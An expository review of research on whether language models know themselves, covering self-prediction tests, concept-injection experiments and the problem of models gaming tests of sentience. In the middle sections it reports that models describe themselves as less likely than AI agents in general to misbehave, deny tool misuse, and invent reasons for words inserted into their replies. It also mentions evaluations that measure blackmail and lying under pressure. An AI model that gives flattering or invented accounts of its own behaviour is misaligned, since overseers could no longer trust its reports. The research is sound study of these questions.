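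Before training, the models did about as well as a predictor that always gave the most common answer to each type of question. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on six datasets left out of the training. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. The researchers also trained models on the same number of examples of each other's behaviour.

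| Predictor | Accuracy on Llama 3.1 70B's behaviour | Accuracy on GPT-4o's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

Each model predicted itself better than the other could, so the advantage can't come from one model being more capable. More training data didn't help the outsider much. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. GPT-3.5, the weakest model tested, had an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points at predicting itself.

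In another experiment, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The training included no questions about the model itself. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, GPT-4o's predictions of its own answers matched its new answers 35.4% of the time and its old ones 21.7%. A model that had memorised its earlier behaviour should have matched the old answers better.

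Binder and colleagues suggest that the models use self-simulation, in which a model internally works out what it would write and then reports the relevant property. This would explain why the models did badly at predicting longer responses, since a model can hardly compose a whole story before writing its first word. When predicting the length of a reply or the name of a story's main character, the models did no better than always guessing the most common answer.

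*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that a model may predict itself better than another model can because the two differ, for example in their training data, and not because it introspects. Suppose Llama associates mountains with Fuji more strongly than GPT-4o does. If Llama is asked how it would complete a sentence about summits, that association can lead it to answer "Fuji", even if it treats the question as one about how the sentence normally ends. Llama would then predict itself correctly without using any knowledge of what sort of model it is.

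The advantage also disappeared on a task closer to what people want to know. Binder and colleagues trained Llama to predict whether it would change an answer in response to influences such as "Are you sure?". Llama was right about itself 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The training also did not consistently help the models on other tests of self-knowledge.

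### Describing a trained habit

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* recounts that Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to do things such as write insecure code, and that the models could then describe the habit, for example by stating "The code I write is insecure". The models had no training in describing the habit and no examples of it in the prompt, as Babu, Yamshchikov and Shpilman (2026) note in *The Quine Test*.

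The models had therefore learned something general about their behaviour from the training. But an outsider who read the same training examples could also predict that the models would write insecure code. Binder and colleagues do not count this kind of knowledge as introspection, because their definition covers only facts that a second model could not report even if it had the first model's training data. A deliberately trained habit may also be unusually easy for a model to describe, because it is likely to be stronger and more uniform than the model's other tendencies.

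### Predictions without special training

Ezra, Weizman and Azaria (2025), in *The Self-Execution Benchmark*, tested 15 models without giving them any training in self-prediction. There were three tasks:

- Associations: the model listed five words that it associated with a target word. In a new session, it said which of several words it would have listed.
- Refusals: the model predicted whether it would answer a request, then received the request. In a third session, it judged whether its response had answered it.
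- Difficulty: the model ranked four exam questions by how hard it would find them. Questions it got wrong counted as hardest, and questions that took it longer to answer counted as harder than those it answered briefly.

OpenAI's o4-mini did best overall, but scored only 63% on associations. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 32% on refusals. The larger models ordered about 70% of pairs correctly by difficulty, and the smaller ones about 60%.

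Ezra and colleagues compare all these scores with a guessing rate of 50%. That baseline is too low for associations, because most of the words were not on the models' lists, so a model that always answered "no" would have scored above 50%. The 70% score on difficulty is not clear evidence of self-knowledge either, since an outsider could also guess that some questions take longer than others, and the researchers did not test one.

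Each model also had to write a question that it would probably get wrong. Nearly all the models wrote questions that they then answered correctly. A small Llama model wrote a question asking for the capital of France and explained that it might choose Berlin.

### The same question about AI agents in general

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, compared models' statements about themselves with several kinds of outside prediction. Their nine behavioural evaluations covered demographic bias, exam knowledge, giving in to pushback, choosing wrong answers that earn more points, misusing tools, lying under pressure, breaking an airline's rules, handing customers over to a human, and harmful acts such as blackmail. They tested six small and medium-sized models, plus Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and ran each of these three with and without written reasoning,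 for a total of twelve entries.

In their test of sycophancy, or giving in to pushback, for example, Llama 3.3 70B answered 20 exam questions in each of 57 subjects. A simulated user then insisted that a different option was correct. For each subject, the researchers measured how often Llama abandoned a correct answer, and they also asked it to predict this rate.

The predictions' score was their correlation with the measured rates across subjects. Correlation depends on whether the predictions rise and fall with the behaviour, regardless of their overall level. If the true rates in three subjects are 25%, 30% and 35%, predictions of 5%, 10% and 15% have a perfect correlation of 1, although each is 20 points too low.

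Llama predicted that it would give in 0% of the time on every subject. A constant prediction can't distinguish one subject from another, so the researchers scored it as zero. When Llama saw the exact questions and the pushback, its predictions had a correlation of +0.20 with its behaviour. The best predictor of where Llama would give in was the average behaviour of the other models, which had a correlation of +0.37 and was calculated without asking Llama anything.

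The averages over all the evaluations and models show a similar pattern.

| Information available | Source of the prediction | Correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | The model, about itself | +0.04 |
| Description of the situation | The model, about AI agents in general | +0.16 |
| The model's record in other situations | The model, about itself | +0.19 |
| The model's record in other situations | Claude Sonnet 4, as an outside analyst | +0.28 |
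| The exact questions | The model, about itself | +0.24 |
| The exact questions | The model, about AI agents in general | +0.28 |
| The exact questions | Other models, about themselves (averaged) | +0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | The average of that behaviour | +0.53 |

The difference between +0.24 and +0.28 is small enough to be chance, so asking about AI agents in general worked about as well as asking the model about itself. The +0.35 overstates how well the individual outsiders did, because averaging several models' answers cancels out some of their errors. Comparing models one at a time is fairer. On that comparison, a model's answers about itself correlated almost as well with another model's behaviour (+0.25 on average) as with its own (+0.27).

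The frontier models' self-reports were not detectably better than those of the smaller models. They scored 0.02 higher on the four evaluations where Blandfort and Pawar could compare them. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.12 to +0.17, so a modest improvement is still possible.

### How much there was to know

A low correlation can also come from noisy measurements. If a model's true rate of giving in is 30%, a test with 20 questions will typically miss that rate by about 10 percentage points. Even predictions that matched every true rate would therefore not correlate perfectly with the measured rates. The correlation those predictions would get is called the noise ceiling.

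Blandfort and Pawar estimated the ceiling that measurement noise puts on a prediction's correlation by simulating repeated measurements and taking the square root of the correlation between them. For example, if repeated measurements correlate at 0.64, the ceiling is 0.8, and a prediction that correlates at 0.24 reaches 30% of it. They left out cases where the simulated measurements correlated below 0.5. In the median remaining case, a model that saw the exact questions reached 27% of the ceiling, so noise explains only a small part of the poor results.

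There must also be something distinctive about a model for it to know. Blandfort and Pawar estimate the distinctive share of its behaviour as:

share = 1 − (r / c)²

Here r is the correlation between the model's behaviour and the average behaviour of the other models, and c is the noise ceiling. If r is 0.6 and c is 0.8, the share is about 0.44. For exam knowledge the share was only about 0.04, because models tend to find the same subjects hard. If a model predicts its own exam knowledge no better than outsiders do, that is therefore only weak evidence that it lacks self-knowledge.

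The share was highest for the airline tasks, at up to about 0.97. When models saw how each task began, their predictions of their own rule-breaking had a correlation of +0.11, compared with −0.09 for their predictions about AI agents in general. Self-knowledge would produce this difference, but other models' answers about themselves had a higher correlation, at +0.24. Each correlation rests on only seven kinds of situation, and the models could not see how the conversation would develop.

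When models had seen the exact questions, their answers about themselves still had a correlation of +0.12 with their behaviour after the researchers removed what other models' behaviour could predict. This partial correlation was the clearest positive sign, and most of it came from the bias and sycophancy evaluations. It could reflect a little self-knowledge, or a general understanding of the questions that the other models' behaviour didn't capture.

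### A flattering shift

Models rated themselves more favourably than they rated AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate means harmful behaviour, their estimates for themselves were 15 percentage points lower, or 9 points lower when they saw the exact questions. On exam knowledge, where a high rate is good, their estimates for themselves were 7 points higher. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the test results, so it is more exploratory than their main comparisons.

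The self-reports underestimated actual behaviour by 0.19 on average. The generic question reduced this bias to 0.07, but the typical error was no smaller because some estimates were much too high. For choosing wrong answers to gain points, models' estimates were only 0.02 too low when the question was about themselves, but 0.31 too high when it was about AI agents in general.

When asked "would you", a model may answer with a rule it has learned to endorse, such as "I would not", instead of estimating how often it breaks that rule. In a follow-up with the six smaller models, 72% of answers about the model itself were exactly zero, compared with 49% when the researchers asked the same questions about AI agents in general. On the tool-misuse evaluation, every model predicted zero for itself in every situation.

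### Giving the description to another model

If models' descriptions of themselves are mostly generic, they should do little to help another model imitate the one that wrote them. Babu and colleagues tested this with ten models and named their test after the quine, a computer program that prints its own code. Each model answered 110 questions about its preferences, such as whether a headline should use a memorable rounded figure or the exact one. Each also wrote a description of itself, which the researchers gave to other models before asking them the same questions.

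They measured how closely two sets of choices matched with a fidelity score:

F = 1 − average JSD

The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how much two models' probabilities of choosing each option differ on a question. F is 1 if the probabilities are the same on every question and 0 if the models always make opposite choices. A fresh copy of the author model scored 0.979, short of 1 because its choices are partly random. Other models, given no description, averaged 0.892.

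With a 500-word description, the other models' average fell slightly, to 0.875. Longer descriptions didn't help, and neither did telling the models to answer as the author would. When the author read its own description, its fidelity to its earlier choices fell to 0.918, a bigger drop than unrelated prose of similar length caused.

A list of the author's answers worked much better. In one group of three models, it raised fidelity from 0.863 to 0.960, so the models could follow information about the author's choices. But the list helped only with the questions it covered. When Babu and colleagues gave the models the author's answers to half of the questions and tested them on the other half, fidelity didn't improve.

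That last result makes the failure of the descriptions harder to interpret. The listed answers were accurate and required no self-knowledge, yet other models could not work out the author's remaining preferences from them. Perhaps those preferences don't follow a pattern simple enough to summarise. Babu and colleagues also point out that a description can be accurate even if another model can't reproduce the author's behaviour from it.

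Self-descriptions did work when there was a simple policy to describe. The researchers had models describe themselves while following policies of about 150 words, such as one favouring caution and human oversight. These descriptions raised other models' fidelity by 0.185, almost as much as the policies themselves did (0.198). The models writing the descriptions had the policy in front of them, so they may just have restated it. Fidelity also started at about 0.68, which left more room for improvement.

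### Training changes what the model has to predict

Blandfort and Pawar also showed four open-weight models sample questions of a particular kind and trained them to state how often they would answer "yes" to such questions. All four became better at predicting their own bias towards saying "yes" on new kinds of questions, and the correlation for DeepSeek V4 Flash rose from −0.17 to about 0.7.

Training a model to predict its own behaviour can also change that behaviour, because the same network produces both. Suppose a model answers "yes" 80% of the time and researchers train it to say so. If the training also lowers the actual rate to 60%, the model's report is out of date. Training it to say 60% may change its behaviour again. The bias towards "yes" moved by an average of 0.27 in Llama during training, but only 0.05 in Gemma. Researchers therefore need to measure the behaviour again after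 training.

Training can also make a model easier for everyone to predict. On the bias evaluation, the correlation between Gemma's self-reports and its behaviour rose by 0.41 after training, but the correlation between other models' average behaviour and Gemma's also rose by 0.12. Subtracting the second increase from the first leaves a gain of 0.29 that may be specific to Gemma.

Blandfort and Pawar then gave newer models the kind of training that Binder and colleagues had used. The table compares how accurately the models predicted properties of single responses with how strongly their self-reports correlated with their behaviour on the wider evaluations.

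| Model | Single responses, before → after | Self-reports, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.8% → 73.6% | +0.18 → +0.19 |
| Qwen3 30B | 34.2% → 70.2% | +0.13 → +0.20 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 52.9% → 64.7% | +0.03 → −0.03 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 62.2% → 71.4% | +0.02 → +0.04 |

### Why the positive and negative results can both hold

Blandfort and Pawar offer a hypothesis to explain this difference. When a model reads a prompt, its network already computes what it is likely to write next, so training only has to teach the model to use that information when asked what it would write. But how often a model gives in to users is a rate across many conversations, which no single run of the network contains. Training could teach the model the rate for a familiar kind of situation, but this would not help it much in others. The hypothesis fits the results of Binder and colleagues, whose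 models succeeded with short answers and failed with long ones.

A model may also be able to predict itself without treating the question as one about itself. In preliminary tests on exam questions, Blandfort and Pawar asked models to predict how another named model would do. The predictions correlated more strongly with the predictor's own performance (+0.28) than with the named model's (+0.21). The models seem to have worked through the questions themselves and used the result regardless of which model they were asked about. This gives a model an advantage in predicting itself, because an outsider can't run the same network, but the advantage was small and did not clearly reappear in the final test.

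Models' descriptions of their trained habits are also compatible with the negative results. A habit such as writing insecure code is one simple pattern that all the training examples show. Nothing comparable teaches a model that it gives in more often on one exam subject than on another, and Blandfort and Pawar note that ordinary training doesn't reward models for keeping track of such tendencies. They propose looking in a model's activations for information about how often it behaves in these ways, which would help show whether the model lacks this information or has it but doesn't report it.

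## Can a self-report be checked against a model's internal state?

Researchers can check a model's predictions about its behaviour by watching what it does, but they usually have no similar way to check what it says about its internal state. For example, if a chatbot says it finds a question interesting, nobody knows whether that is true.

Perez and Long (2023), in *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports*, proposed training models on many questions about themselves that have known answers, while avoiding training that biases what they say about themselves. Researchers could then ask about states that might matter morally, such as conscious experiences and desires. To judge how far to trust the answers, they would check whether a model's reports stay the same in different contexts, whether similar models give similar reports, and whether evidence from inside the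 network supports the reports.

This works only if accuracy on the checkable questions carries over to the ones that can't be checked. Blandfort and Pawar's results are discouraging, since training models to predict their own short responses barely improved their wider self-reports.

Researchers can also create a fact for the model to report. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic describes how Plunkett and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o to make decisions using randomly generated weights, much as a buyer might count a flat's price twice as heavily as its size. The model then reported the weights accurately without seeing its own choices. According to Singh and colleagues, Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have stored these facts about itself during training. To test whether a model can monitor its current state,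 researchers need a state that changes from moment to moment.

### Guessing one's own temperature

The sampling temperature is a setting that controls how randomly the software picks the next token. If the network gives token i a probability pᵢ, the software picks it with probability:

qᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σ pⱼ^(1/T)

Here T is the temperature, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20%. At a temperature of 0.5, the software picks the more likely one 94% of the time. At a temperature of 2, it does so only 67% of the time, so unusual words appear more often.

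According to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), Comsa and Shanahan (2025) found that a model could correctly identify its temperature after writing a sentence. They accept this as a minimal form of introspection. They define a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and is causally linked to it. The temperature example qualifies because the temperature affected the words, and the model inferred the temperature from reading them.

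Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) argue that this temperature report is not introspection. They require introspection to give information about the AI's internal states more reliably than any process that a third party could use with the same or less computation and no special knowledge of the situation. The report fails this test because another model could infer the temperature from the same prompt and sentence, and the first model was no more accurate about itself.

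This definition of privileged access limits how much computation an outside observer can use. Without that limit, no model would ever have privileged access, because someone with a copy of the network and unlimited time could compute anything about it. The definition also excludes observers with special knowledge, such as the engineer who set the temperature and therefore already knows it.

The software applies the temperature after the network has computed its probabilities, so the network's only evidence of the temperature is the words that come out. The model could still have had an advantage over the outsider, because it could compare those words with its own token probabilities, which the outsider doesn't have. Models' entropy response to prefills shows that they do register how surprising each word is. The result suggests that the model did not use this information to judge its temperature,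 or that the information didn't help.

The disagreement is partly about what to call introspection. Singh and colleagues note that some philosophers think people know their own minds by the same kind of inference they use to understand others. Someone who notices she has been snapping at her colleagues may conclude that she is in a bad mood, and Comsa and Shanahan's definition would count this as introspection. But Song and colleagues' definition is more useful if researchers want to learn something from a self-report that they could not learn more easily elsewhere, as when a hungry person tells others what they could otherwise only guess from her face.

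### Comparing grammar judgements with probabilities

Researchers can directly measure a model's token probabilities, which are internal to the model. Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) compared models' stated judgements about language, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, with the probabilities the models assigned to the sentences. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model's judgements matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

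As with self-prediction, agreement alone would prove little, and the comparison with other models also has to allow for similarity. Suppose a model's judgements match its own probabilities on 85% of sentences, an unrelated model's on 75%, and a near-copy's on 85%. The ten-point gap then comes from how similar the models are and isn't evidence of privileged access. Lindsey reports that Song, Hu and Mahowald found no advantage beyond what this similarity would produce.

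The study tested fairly small models. Its result also doesn't prove that they can't report their probabilities, because a model might judge grammar without using those probabilities.

### Labels that the words give away

Ji-An and colleagues (2025) checked a model's answers against its activations. They sorted sentences into two groups by how strongly the model's activations for each one aligned with a chosen direction. They then showed the model some sentences with their group labels and asked it to label new ones. The model did better than chance, which they took as evidence that it could monitor its activations.

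Singh and colleagues found that the labels could be predicted from the words themselves. For some directions, a simple classifier given only the network's initial representation of the words matched or outperformed the model. For others, the labels followed the meaning of the sentences, such as whether they described something unethical. When Singh and colleagues chose a direction unrelated to the meaning, Llama 3.1 8B did little better than if it had always given the more common label.

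They found the same problem in a study by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026), who gave models false statements, such as that Rome is the capital of France. The models had to predict, on a three-level scale, how strongly their activations favoured the remembered answer and the false one. Gemma 3 27B was right 48% of the time about the remembered answer. A classifier that saw only the subject and the false answer ("France" and "Rome") was right 57% of the time.

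### Planting a concept

Lindsey's solution was to change the model's internal state while leaving the text the same. To find an activation pattern for "bread", he recorded a model's activations after "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. He then injected the pattern into one layer:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the layer's normal activations, v is the pattern for the concept, and α is the injection strength. In the prompt, researchers told the model that they could inject "thoughts" into its network, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. The injection began just before this question and continued while the model answered.

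Lindsey requires introspection to meet four criteria:

- Accuracy: the report must be correct.
- Grounding: the report must depend on the state, so that a different state would have led to a different report.
- Internality: the state must influence the report from inside the network. The model can't just infer the state from text it has already written.
- Metacognitive representation: the model must register something about the state before it reports it. Turning the state directly into words is not enough.

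The last criterion explains why Lindsey asked whether the model had noticed anything. If a researcher injects a pattern for "love" and asks what the model is thinking about, it may answer "I am thinking about love" because the injection makes that word more likely. But the pattern has no obvious connection to the answer "yes, I detect an injected thought".

A trial counted as a success only if the answer was coherent, reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and named the right concept. In one failure, the model denied noticing anything, wrote "my typical amphitheaters", and only then reported an injected thought about amphitheatres, which it could by then have worked out from its own words.

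Lindsey tested nine Claude models, all since replaced by newer versions. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 did best. Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials across 50 randomly chosen words when the injection was at the best strength and in a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network. None of the nine models gave a false alarm in 100 trials without an injection.

The injections also did not make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions that it normally answered with "no". To check whether the model was claiming to notice a thought only as a way to mention the injected concept, Lindsey told it to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. It still detected the injection in 18% of 50 trials.

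The prompt made a large difference. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injecting a concept raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but just two of 50 answers suggested that the model recognised the concept. Models also added details that the experiment can't verify and that may be confabulations, such as that a thought felt "artificially placed".

### Disowning an inserted word

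Lindsey also tested whether a model checks its earlier intentions when it decides whether it meant to say something. He showed the model a sentence and asked which word came to mind, but prefilled its reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread". He then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually replied that the word was an accident.

Next, Lindsey injected the pattern for "bread" while the model was reading the sentence, before the prefilled reply. Opus 4.1 now often accepted the word as intentional and invented a reason for it. Injecting an unrelated word was less effective, and injecting "bread" after the reply did not have a similar effect. Opus 4 and 4.1 again showed the largest effects, but this time the best layer was only slightly past the middle of the network. Lindsey concludes that the models use different mechanisms in the two experiments.

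The text before the model's answer was the same with or without the injection, so the change in the answer must have come from inside the network. But the new answer was wrong, because Lindsey had still inserted the word. The experiment is therefore evidence that the report depends on an earlier internal state, but not that the report is reliable.

It is also unclear whether that state was an intention. As in G. and Lindsey's experiment with prefills, the change may have affected how the model processed the text before the reply. Lindsey checked that the model could still copy out the sentence, so the injection had not overwritten the text. But he acknowledges that the model might work out again what it would have said instead of retrieving a stored intention, or do something in between.

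### Noticing something without knowing what

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), Lederman and Mahowald repeated the injection experiment on two large open-weight models, using 821 concepts. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar and colleagues studied the smaller Gemma 3 27B, using 500 concepts. All three models detected injections much more often than they correctly named the concept.

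| Model | Noticed an injection | Named the concept correctly | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B, best layer for each measure | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, best layer for each measure | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma 3 27B, weak injection | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| The same, with its tendency to refuse removed | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |

The figures for Qwen and Llama leave out incoherent answers. A model that gives false alarms nearly 10% of the time could plausibly give none in only 30 trials. The naming rates may also be too high, since Lederman and Mahowald's grader accepted related words, such as "cold" for "snow".

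Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong answers, 3,542 (74.8%) were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong answer. Qwen also gives "apple" a 97% probability when asked to "Name a word", so it seems to fall back on a default answer. If the model had partial access to the injected concept, its wrong guesses should have been related to that concept. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model detects that something is unusual and then guesses what it is. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of how people may notice that something has affected them and then make up an explanation.

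The right answers may not come from introspection either, because injecting "bread" makes a model more likely to talk about bread. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, Qwen detected it about as often as before, but mentioned the concept much less when the injection was in the later layers. Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into the answer, and right ones appeared later, up to about 43 words in on average at one layer. Lindsey's scoring rule requires a model to report an injected thought before naming the concept, but it can't rule out that the injection then supplied the name. Lindsey considers the initial detection the part that needs explaining.

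Macar and colleagues found that Gemma uses largely separate mechanisms to notice an injected concept and to name it. Some features in its later layers normally push it to answer "no" when asked whether it detects an injected thought, and an injection suppresses them. When the researchers restored these features to their normal level during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they also started Gemma's answer with "Yes, I detect an injected thought", the rate at which it could name the concept fell only from 57.7% to 46.2%.

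### Ruling out a tendency to say yes

Injecting a thought into a model may make it more likely to answer "yes" to any question. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports that in small models, injections raised the score for "yes" as much on control questions as on the question about injected thoughts, so the apparent detection was only a general shift towards "yes".

Larger models show less of this general shift, but Lederman and Mahowald found that the experiment's framing could produce it. While injecting concepts into Qwen, they asked it whether someone had injected a thought into a different model, about which it had no information. At many layers, Qwen said "yes" as often as it did about itself. Even at one of the better layers, it claimed to feel that it had hands in 29% of trials and agreed in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At that layer, it reported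 injected thoughts in itself more often than it made either of these claims, so the general shift doesn't account for all of its reports about itself.

Researchers had interpreted the gap between Qwen's answers about itself and its answers about another model as evidence that Qwen has direct access to its own states. They lost confidence in this interpretation when they found that a longer prompt lowered detection even if it asked Qwen about itself, because the original prompt about the other model had also been longer.

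In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) showed three open-weight models ten labelled tokens and injected a concept at one token or at none. Instead of answering yes or no, the model had to give the label of the affected token or answer "none". They scored only the first token of its answer, so the model had no earlier output to learn from.

| Model | Found the right token | Correctly answered "none" |
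|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |

These are averages over six ways of labelling the tokens. Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time, and a greater willingness to say "yes" wouldn't help a model choose the right one. Random patterns of the same size left accuracy below chance, so the models were not just responding to the size of the disturbance. Zou and colleagues used only the 300 concepts that each model had located best in earlier trials, so the figures probably overstate how well the models would do with other concepts. Performance also depended heavily on the labels. With shuffled digits, Llama wrongly reported an injection in about 87% of the trials without one.

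One small group of components affected whether the models reported a change, and one or two others affected which position they named. When the researchers combined signals from injections at two positions, the position the models named usually matched the second group's signal. Neither group had to identify the concept, so the study is further evidence that a model can detect a change without identifying it.

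### An unusual state, or an injected thought?

Singh and colleagues accept that injection experiments require privileged access, because the text contains no clue to the injection, but they question what the model has access to. In Lindsey's trials, an injection always coincided with an unusual internal state, so a model could succeed by detecting anything unusual.

To test whether models can distinguish manipulation of their activations from manipulation through the text, researchers added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept but left its activations unchanged. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often reported these as injections too. When the researchers offered a third answer for manipulation through the text, the models still couldn't reliably tell the two apart. Llama favoured "injection" and Qwen favoured "no intervention".

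Singh and colleagues also argue that privileged access is not enough for introspection in the strong sense. They want evidence that the network represents facts about its own representations. A simple program could print "my activations were altered" whenever one of its internal values exceeded a threshold. The report would be accurate and depend on an internal state, but few people would say the program was examining itself.

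Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an unusual internal change is a form of introspection if the report depends on the change, doesn't rely on the model's output and isn't a direct translation of the change into words. This seems reasonable for a modest notion of introspection. A person who feels dizzy may not know whether illness or a spinning chair caused it, but she still knows that she is dizzy. Singh and colleagues' control shows that the tested models can't reliably identify the cause of their unusual state, so the claim "I detect an injected thought" is too specific, but the models may still have some access to the state itself.

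### Reports that training and prompts hold back

A model may also register an injection without reporting it. In trials where the models denied noticing anything, Lederman and Mahowald found that "yes" was often 10 to 1,000 times more likely relative to "no" in the middle layers than in trials without an injection. Later layers suppressed this signal.

Post-training seems both to create the ability to report injections and to limit it. Before post-training, Gemma claimed to detect an injected thought in about 40% of trials, whether or not there was one. Macar and colleagues traced the change through OLMo's stages of training and found that the model began to distinguish trials with an injection from those without only after learning from pairs of better and worse replies. But post-training also teaches models to deny having thoughts, which may be why removing Gemma's tendency to refuse raised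 detection so much. Adding a single trained pattern to Gemma's activations raised detection by about 75 percentage points on concepts not seen in training, without adding false alarms.

A better prompt can also raise the detection rate. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), researchers injected a concept only during an earlier part of the conversation, so the model had to rely on stored results from that part. Macar and colleagues report that detection rose from 0.3% to 39.9% when the prompt included accurate information about how introspection might work.

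Making a model report more often does not always make its reports more accurate. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) tested vision-language models by injecting a concept while the model looked at an image, along with a second pattern meant to encourage reports. With one prompt, the second pattern raised reports of injections from zero to 80% of trials, and 38.7% of trials produced a correct report. With another prompt, it mainly caused false alarms, at a rate of 83%. With a prompt adapted from Lindsey's, the model claimed to notice an injection in 39% of trials but gave a correct report in only 2.7%. In 49% of trials, it listed the injected concept among the things it could see in the image.

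## What would a test need to rule out before a pass counts as self-knowledge?

Some confounds, such as the speaker's name in a screenshot, affect only one kind of test. Others affect nearly every test of a language model because they come from the model's training data, how developers trained it and how people interpret its words.

### Models have read about the tests

Unlike Gallup's chimpanzees, which knew nothing about mirror tests, a language model has very likely been trained on descriptions of the mark test, philosophy papers on introspection and stories about machines that become self-aware. When someone shows it a screenshot and asks what it sees, it can answer "That's me" because such stories usually continue that way.

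In an essay on YFile (2023), a news site of York University in Canada, the philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch call this the gaming problem. A system games a test when it lacks an ability but uses human-generated data to reproduce the behaviour that people treat as evidence of it. The system doesn't need to intend to deceive. Their simplest example is a robotic patient at Imperial College London, which makes pained faces when a trainee doctor presses too hard. A grimace is good evidence of pain in a person, but this robot only detects pressure and produces a programmed expression in response.

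Birch (2024), in *The Edge of Sentience*, compares gaming to greenwashing. When he looked for investment funds that would let a small charity avoid fossil fuels, he found some that screened companies against a list of criteria. Oil and gas corporations were still among these funds' largest holdings because they had found ways to meet the criteria. Birch adds that a company that meets every criterion on an imperfect list may even be less likely to be environmentally friendly than one that misses a few.

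An obvious remedy is to keep the relevant text away from the model. Susan Schneider, who devised a test of machine consciousness with Edwin Turner, suggested "boxing in" the AI so that it could not learn about consciousness from the internet or books. Birch objects that a language model needs far more text than anyone could vet, so effective boxing would leave it unable to pass even if it were conscious. *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024) describes the same dilemma. A model trained without any language about consciousness presumably couldn't understand the test, but a model trained on such language may pass by imitation.

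### When a new task escapes the problem

These arguments are about sentience, the capacity to feel, and nobody has known correct answers to compare a system's claims against. Many claims to self-knowledge can be checked, so gaming is a less serious problem for them.

A model can game a test by copying the passing response from text if that response is the same for every model, as with "I recognise myself" or "I feel unsure about this". A test is much harder to game if the right response changes from trial to trial and depends on a fact that nobody has written down. A model can learn from the papers about the mirror and the three cubes that it should look for the mirror, but not what colour its robot will be in a given trial. Similarly, it can learn from Hampton's papers that it should decline when it is unsure, but not which questions it will be unsure about.

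Ackerman designed his games around this principle. In his baseline tests, models sometimes declined a short-answer question, saying they did not know the answer, but he did not count these explanations as evidence of introspection.

A new task rules out only memorised answers. The model may still succeed in other ways, for example by noticing which questions look hard. A task also stops being new once models train on descriptions of it. Andrews and Birch imagine a chatbot that is asked to advertise a soldering iron and instead pleads with the user to accept that it is sentient. They point out that their essay will enter the training data, so a model that later produced the same plea would prove very little. Researchers can keep using a published procedure if they write new items and draw new random answers each time.

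Birch concludes that no linguistic behaviour can establish sentience in a language model, and that researchers should look for evidence in the model's underlying computations. Experiments that inject a concept into a network partly do this, because the text contains no clue to the right answer.

### Trained modesty and denial

During post-training, developers decide much of what a model says about itself. In the chapter *Against Complacency*, written in 2023, Birch reports that AI companies had explicitly instructed their models to describe themselves as non-sentient, and that many users seemed not to believe the denials. A scripted denial is no better evidence than a scripted claim of sentience, because the model would give the same answer whether or not it was sentient.

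Scripted modesty can also make a model fail a test it could pass, which may be why some models denied noticing injected thoughts or disowned their own writing. Researchers can detect a script by changing the fact a question is about and checking whether the answer changes. For example, they can ask a model whether it can answer an obscure question, then put the answer in the prompt and ask again. If the model says "no" both times, its response isn't based on the information it has.

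Another approach is to ask a question that doesn't require a boast or a confession. Blandfort and Pawar asked models directly how often they would show a behaviour, and also which of two situations would bring out more of it. Across all evaluations, the comparisons had an average correlation of +0.22 with the models' behaviour, compared with +0.04 for the direct question. On the tool-misuse evaluation, where models mostly denied they would do anything wrong, the correlation was zero for the direct question and +0.21 for the comparisons.

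This probably isn't self-knowledge that the denials had hidden. Estimates about AI agents in general had a correlation of +0.26 with the models' behaviour on the same evaluation, so the models may just have been more willing to use what they knew about AI agents. Blandfort and Pawar also ran a list experiment, a survey method for embarrassing topics in which respondents say how many statements on a list are true of them, but not which ones. It recovered no useful information where direct questions had failed. Researchers should therefore check for trained modesty without assuming that every failure conceals an ability.

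### Whether animal tests carry over

No single behaviour proves that an animal is sentient or knows itself, so researchers look for many different signs. Birch explains that this works for animals because an animal such as an octopus has no information about which behaviours people find convincing. If it shows a long and varied list of signs of pain, the best explanation is that it feels pain. A language model could have learned every sign on the list from the same body of human text, so ten signs may be hardly better evidence than one. Birch makes an exception for a neuron-by-neuron copy of an animal's brain, which would not have learned its behaviour from human text.

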